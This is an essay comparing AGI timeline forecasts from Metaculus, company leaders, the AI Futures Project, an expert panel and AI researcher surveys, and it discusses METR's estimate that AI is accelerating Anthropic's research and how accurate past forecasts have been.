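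METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was already fast in the earlier period by Epoch's measure. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

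Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's past criticism of Anthropic is some reason to trust its judgment. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about AI's usefulness, because the sample was small and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

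Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute keeps to its old growth rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

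rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, speeding up progress two to three times therefore takes about four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times. If better AI then speeds up research, progress could compound very quickly.

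Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later questioned them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that companies have good reason to give researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive, and that METR did not rule out this added compute as a cause of the speed-up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that allowing for it cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli also doubts that researchers are many times faster. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. From this, Tadepalli calculates that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast.

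Those objections concern how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tadepalli's more basic objection is that even a large speed-up wouldn't show that general ability is close. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs in other fields, as people with later forecasts have usually argued. METR measured well-specified tasks, so its result shouldn't change the forecasts of people who already expected progress to stall on other kinds of tasks.

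The objection is strongest for the general question's model-car test. Faster AI research might produce methods that need fewer physical trials, or better simulations to replace them. But METR's figures don't measure either, and a forecaster could accept them without changing their forecast date for that test.

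## How do the medians compare with company leaders, other forecasters and surveys?

The general question's median of April 2030 is later than the dates company leaders gave in early 2025, and much earlier than those in most expert surveys. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, and much of the rest comes from forecasting different events.

80,000 Hours quoted the company leaders' statements, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid progress, summarized them as predicting AGI within five years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, lists its members' past medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) added new forecasts on 10 November. The expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters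 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing panel, and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a personal estimate on 27 November 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Source | What is forecast | Date of forecast | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | Announcement of one system that passes four easier tests | 26 Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 |
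| Metaculus, general question | Announcement of one system that passes four harder tests, including robotics | Early Dec 2026 | Apr 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Country of geniuses" in a data center | Jan 2025 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | Jan 2025 | Jan 2028 to Jan 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | Early 2025 | Within five years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Apr 2026 | About mid-2029 |
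| Eli Lifland | Same | Apr 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Same, with no deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Nov 2026 | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Apr–May 2026 | 2050 |
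| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Oct 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Oct 2023 | 2116 |

If an AI matched top experts at all desk work in 2029, Kokotajlo's forecast would be about right, but the general question would stay open if nobody had shown the AI assembling the model car.

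The rows also differ in what people must do before the milestone counts as reached. The Metaculus question requires an announcement. AI Impacts asks only when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone adopts them. The expert panel's question requires a product on sale below a price limit, and then a majority of panelists must accept that it is AGI. These questions would have different medians even if everyone expected the same technical progress.

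### Company leaders

Altman's January 2025 statement, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," gives no date. The five-year limit in the table comes from *AI 2027*, which summarizes what all three leaders had predicted. The five years end in April 2030, the same month as the general question's current median.

Amodei and Hassabis were more specific. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" was quite likely within two to three years. Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away, though he had said "as soon as 10 years" the previous autumn. None of these periods had ended by early December 2026, and Amodei's doesn't begin until January 2027, so critics who say the leaders' predictions have failed are judging at least these ones too early.

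It's hard to tell whether company leaders moved their forecasts later during 2025, as Metaculus did, because none of them keeps a dated record of medians as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Some researchers at AI companies clearly didn't move theirs. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that company researchers they respect were "doubling down" on predictions that AI would soon automate AI research, in private as well as in public. By September, OpenAI's president was saying that AGI had already arrived, though without defining it.

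Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release. Altman's change of tone coincided with o3, which was a large advance. But a preview of the next model is better evidence about the next year than about the next five years. The hope that o3's reasoning would carry over to ordinary tasks faded during 2025.

Company leaders also have billions of dollars to raise, and an early date for AGI helps to justify the spending. They may be sincere, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies and investors are more likely to fund them. Either way, leaders would probably name early dates whether or not AGI was near, so their forecasts are limited evidence. But Kokotajlo and colleagues fairly point out that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't happen. Some insiders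 do expect it, which is slight evidence that it will.

### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 a month later. In August it was the end of 2029, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, and January 2035 by January 2026. Each ended up about three and a half years later than it started, roughly the same shift as in the general question's median from its low point in February 2025.

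Part of the change came from corrections to the group's model. 80,000 Hours reports that the first version didn't account for AI improvements getting harder to find, and that including this added one to two years. Lifland also cites other corrections. These are reasons to distrust the earlier calculation, but they provide little evidence about how fast AI was progressing in 2025.

Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. *AI 2027* sets its crucial events in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The most likely year and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability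 passes 50%.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old most likely year with different kinds of new figures. Some articles also treated the default dates on the group's website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's slower assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

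In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. They now thought METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was then November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, a gap of more than two years even though they work together and share a model.

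The change in November was much larger. All of the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts before 2028. That was well above the 25% chance that the general question's forecasters gave on 26 October to their own event happening by late March 2028.

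The METR report was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimates, and in these the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding a lower estimate for May 2026 made the median later. This procedure is correct if the 1.7 figure is right, but if the figure is too high, it discards the runs that were most likely under the model and keeps the extreme ones. METR called its figure for AI's share of the speed-up a guess, and Tadepalli disputes it.

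The forecast also rests on two other extrapolations. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them gives mid-2028. The forecast was published quickly, with a warning of possible errors.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for a pause, new laws or a war. The same authors want companies to pause. If companies did, the authors' 2027 date would go untested and the Metaculus median should move later.

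### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation.

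The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. The definition has no robotics test, but it covers far more office work than Metaculus' four tests do, and a system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify.

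Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than directly forecasting when AI would meet this definition. They first gave the chance of such agreement before 2100 and then, assuming it would happen, said when. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the date at 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

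Because of the condition, 2050 is earlier than an ordinary median would be. If the event has an 80% chance of happening before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between the median and the upper quartile, which is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them. By the same method, the experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039. In June 2026, the general question's forecasters gave a 75% chance of their event by June 2041.

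The agreement rule has the opposite effect, making the date later than the panelists' own view of the technology would suggest. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035 still has to guess when most of a divided panel will agree that it has. That could take years, since people disagree about whether current models already meet the much simpler criteria of the weak question.

Another answer suggests that the rule matters a good deal. Panelists also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above. If they give only about a 20% chance to agreed AGI by then, some of them must foresee AI becoming as important as agriculture without a majority vote that AGI exists. They may think AI can transform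 the world while failing at a few occupations, or they may doubt that their colleagues would agree that AGI exists.

The panel also became more optimistic between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. On Metaculus, by contrast, the general question's median was later in June 2026 than in early 2025.

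### AI researchers and a longer individual view

AI Impacts surveys a much larger group with less practice at forecasting. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. The organizers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would be no more likely to answer than others. They also randomly assigned different versions of the questions.

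One randomly assigned group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median was 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* that way, and the median was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second event can't come later than the first. The 69-year gap means researchers' answers depend heavily on wording, so neither date deserves much weight as a precise estimate. The survey's leader calls the forecasts "rough estimates".

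*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would bias the results toward early dates. AI Impacts found a bias toward later dates, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner but were less likely to reply. Both effects are probably small compared with the effect of question wording.

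A bigger problem is that the 2047 date is old. It comes from October 2023, before the first reasoning models, and was already 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. More than 1,000 took part (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Their median date was about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published its model's solution to one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

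Erdil's forecast, by contrast, takes account of 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. In the same month, the lowest probability that Lifland and colleagues gave for a similar event was 35%, with a deadline one year earlier. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, ten years later than the general question's median, though full automation requires far more than passing that question's four tests.

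### Who has been most accurate so far?

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Several forecasts were much too low. Todd, who sits on the expert panel, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast $38 billion for the largest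 company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, its authors estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

This comparison is informal, and Todd, who had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, chose which forecasts to include. Todd does report personal misses, such as giving a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The general finding doesn't hold for every group, since the AI Digest respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were about right on most benchmarks. People who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey for fun may know more about benchmarks than the average economist.

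Company leaders' good record on six-month forecasts is also little help in judging their dates for AGI. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, a predicted wait of two to three years would become two to nine years. Amodei's window would then run from January 2027 to January 2034, and Hassabis's from 2028 to 2040. Those ranges include the dates of nearly everyone in the table except the surveyed experts and researchers.

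A run of accurate short-term forecasts should still change some minds. If a reader gives a 30% chance to a theory on which AGI arrives around 2030 and 70% to one on which it arrives after 2045, and the results of the past 18 months were twice as likely under the first theory as under the second, the reader should raise the first to about 46%. But on another theory, AGI arrives late because AI very quickly masters anything with a clear score but takes decades to replace people in their jobs. That theory predicted the same benchmark results, so they support it just as much.

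The economic forecasts give it some further support, though AI companies' revenue is evidence against it. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The panel's definition of AGI is about outperforming professionals at their work, so GDP and employment are arguably closer to that definition than a mathematics score is.

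In spring 2026 the superforecasters' median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date, but their median for agreed AGI was 2047. They evidently think most of the 19 years between those dates will go on problems that METR's software tasks don't measure, so they could be wrong about the software date by a year or more without changing their AGI date.
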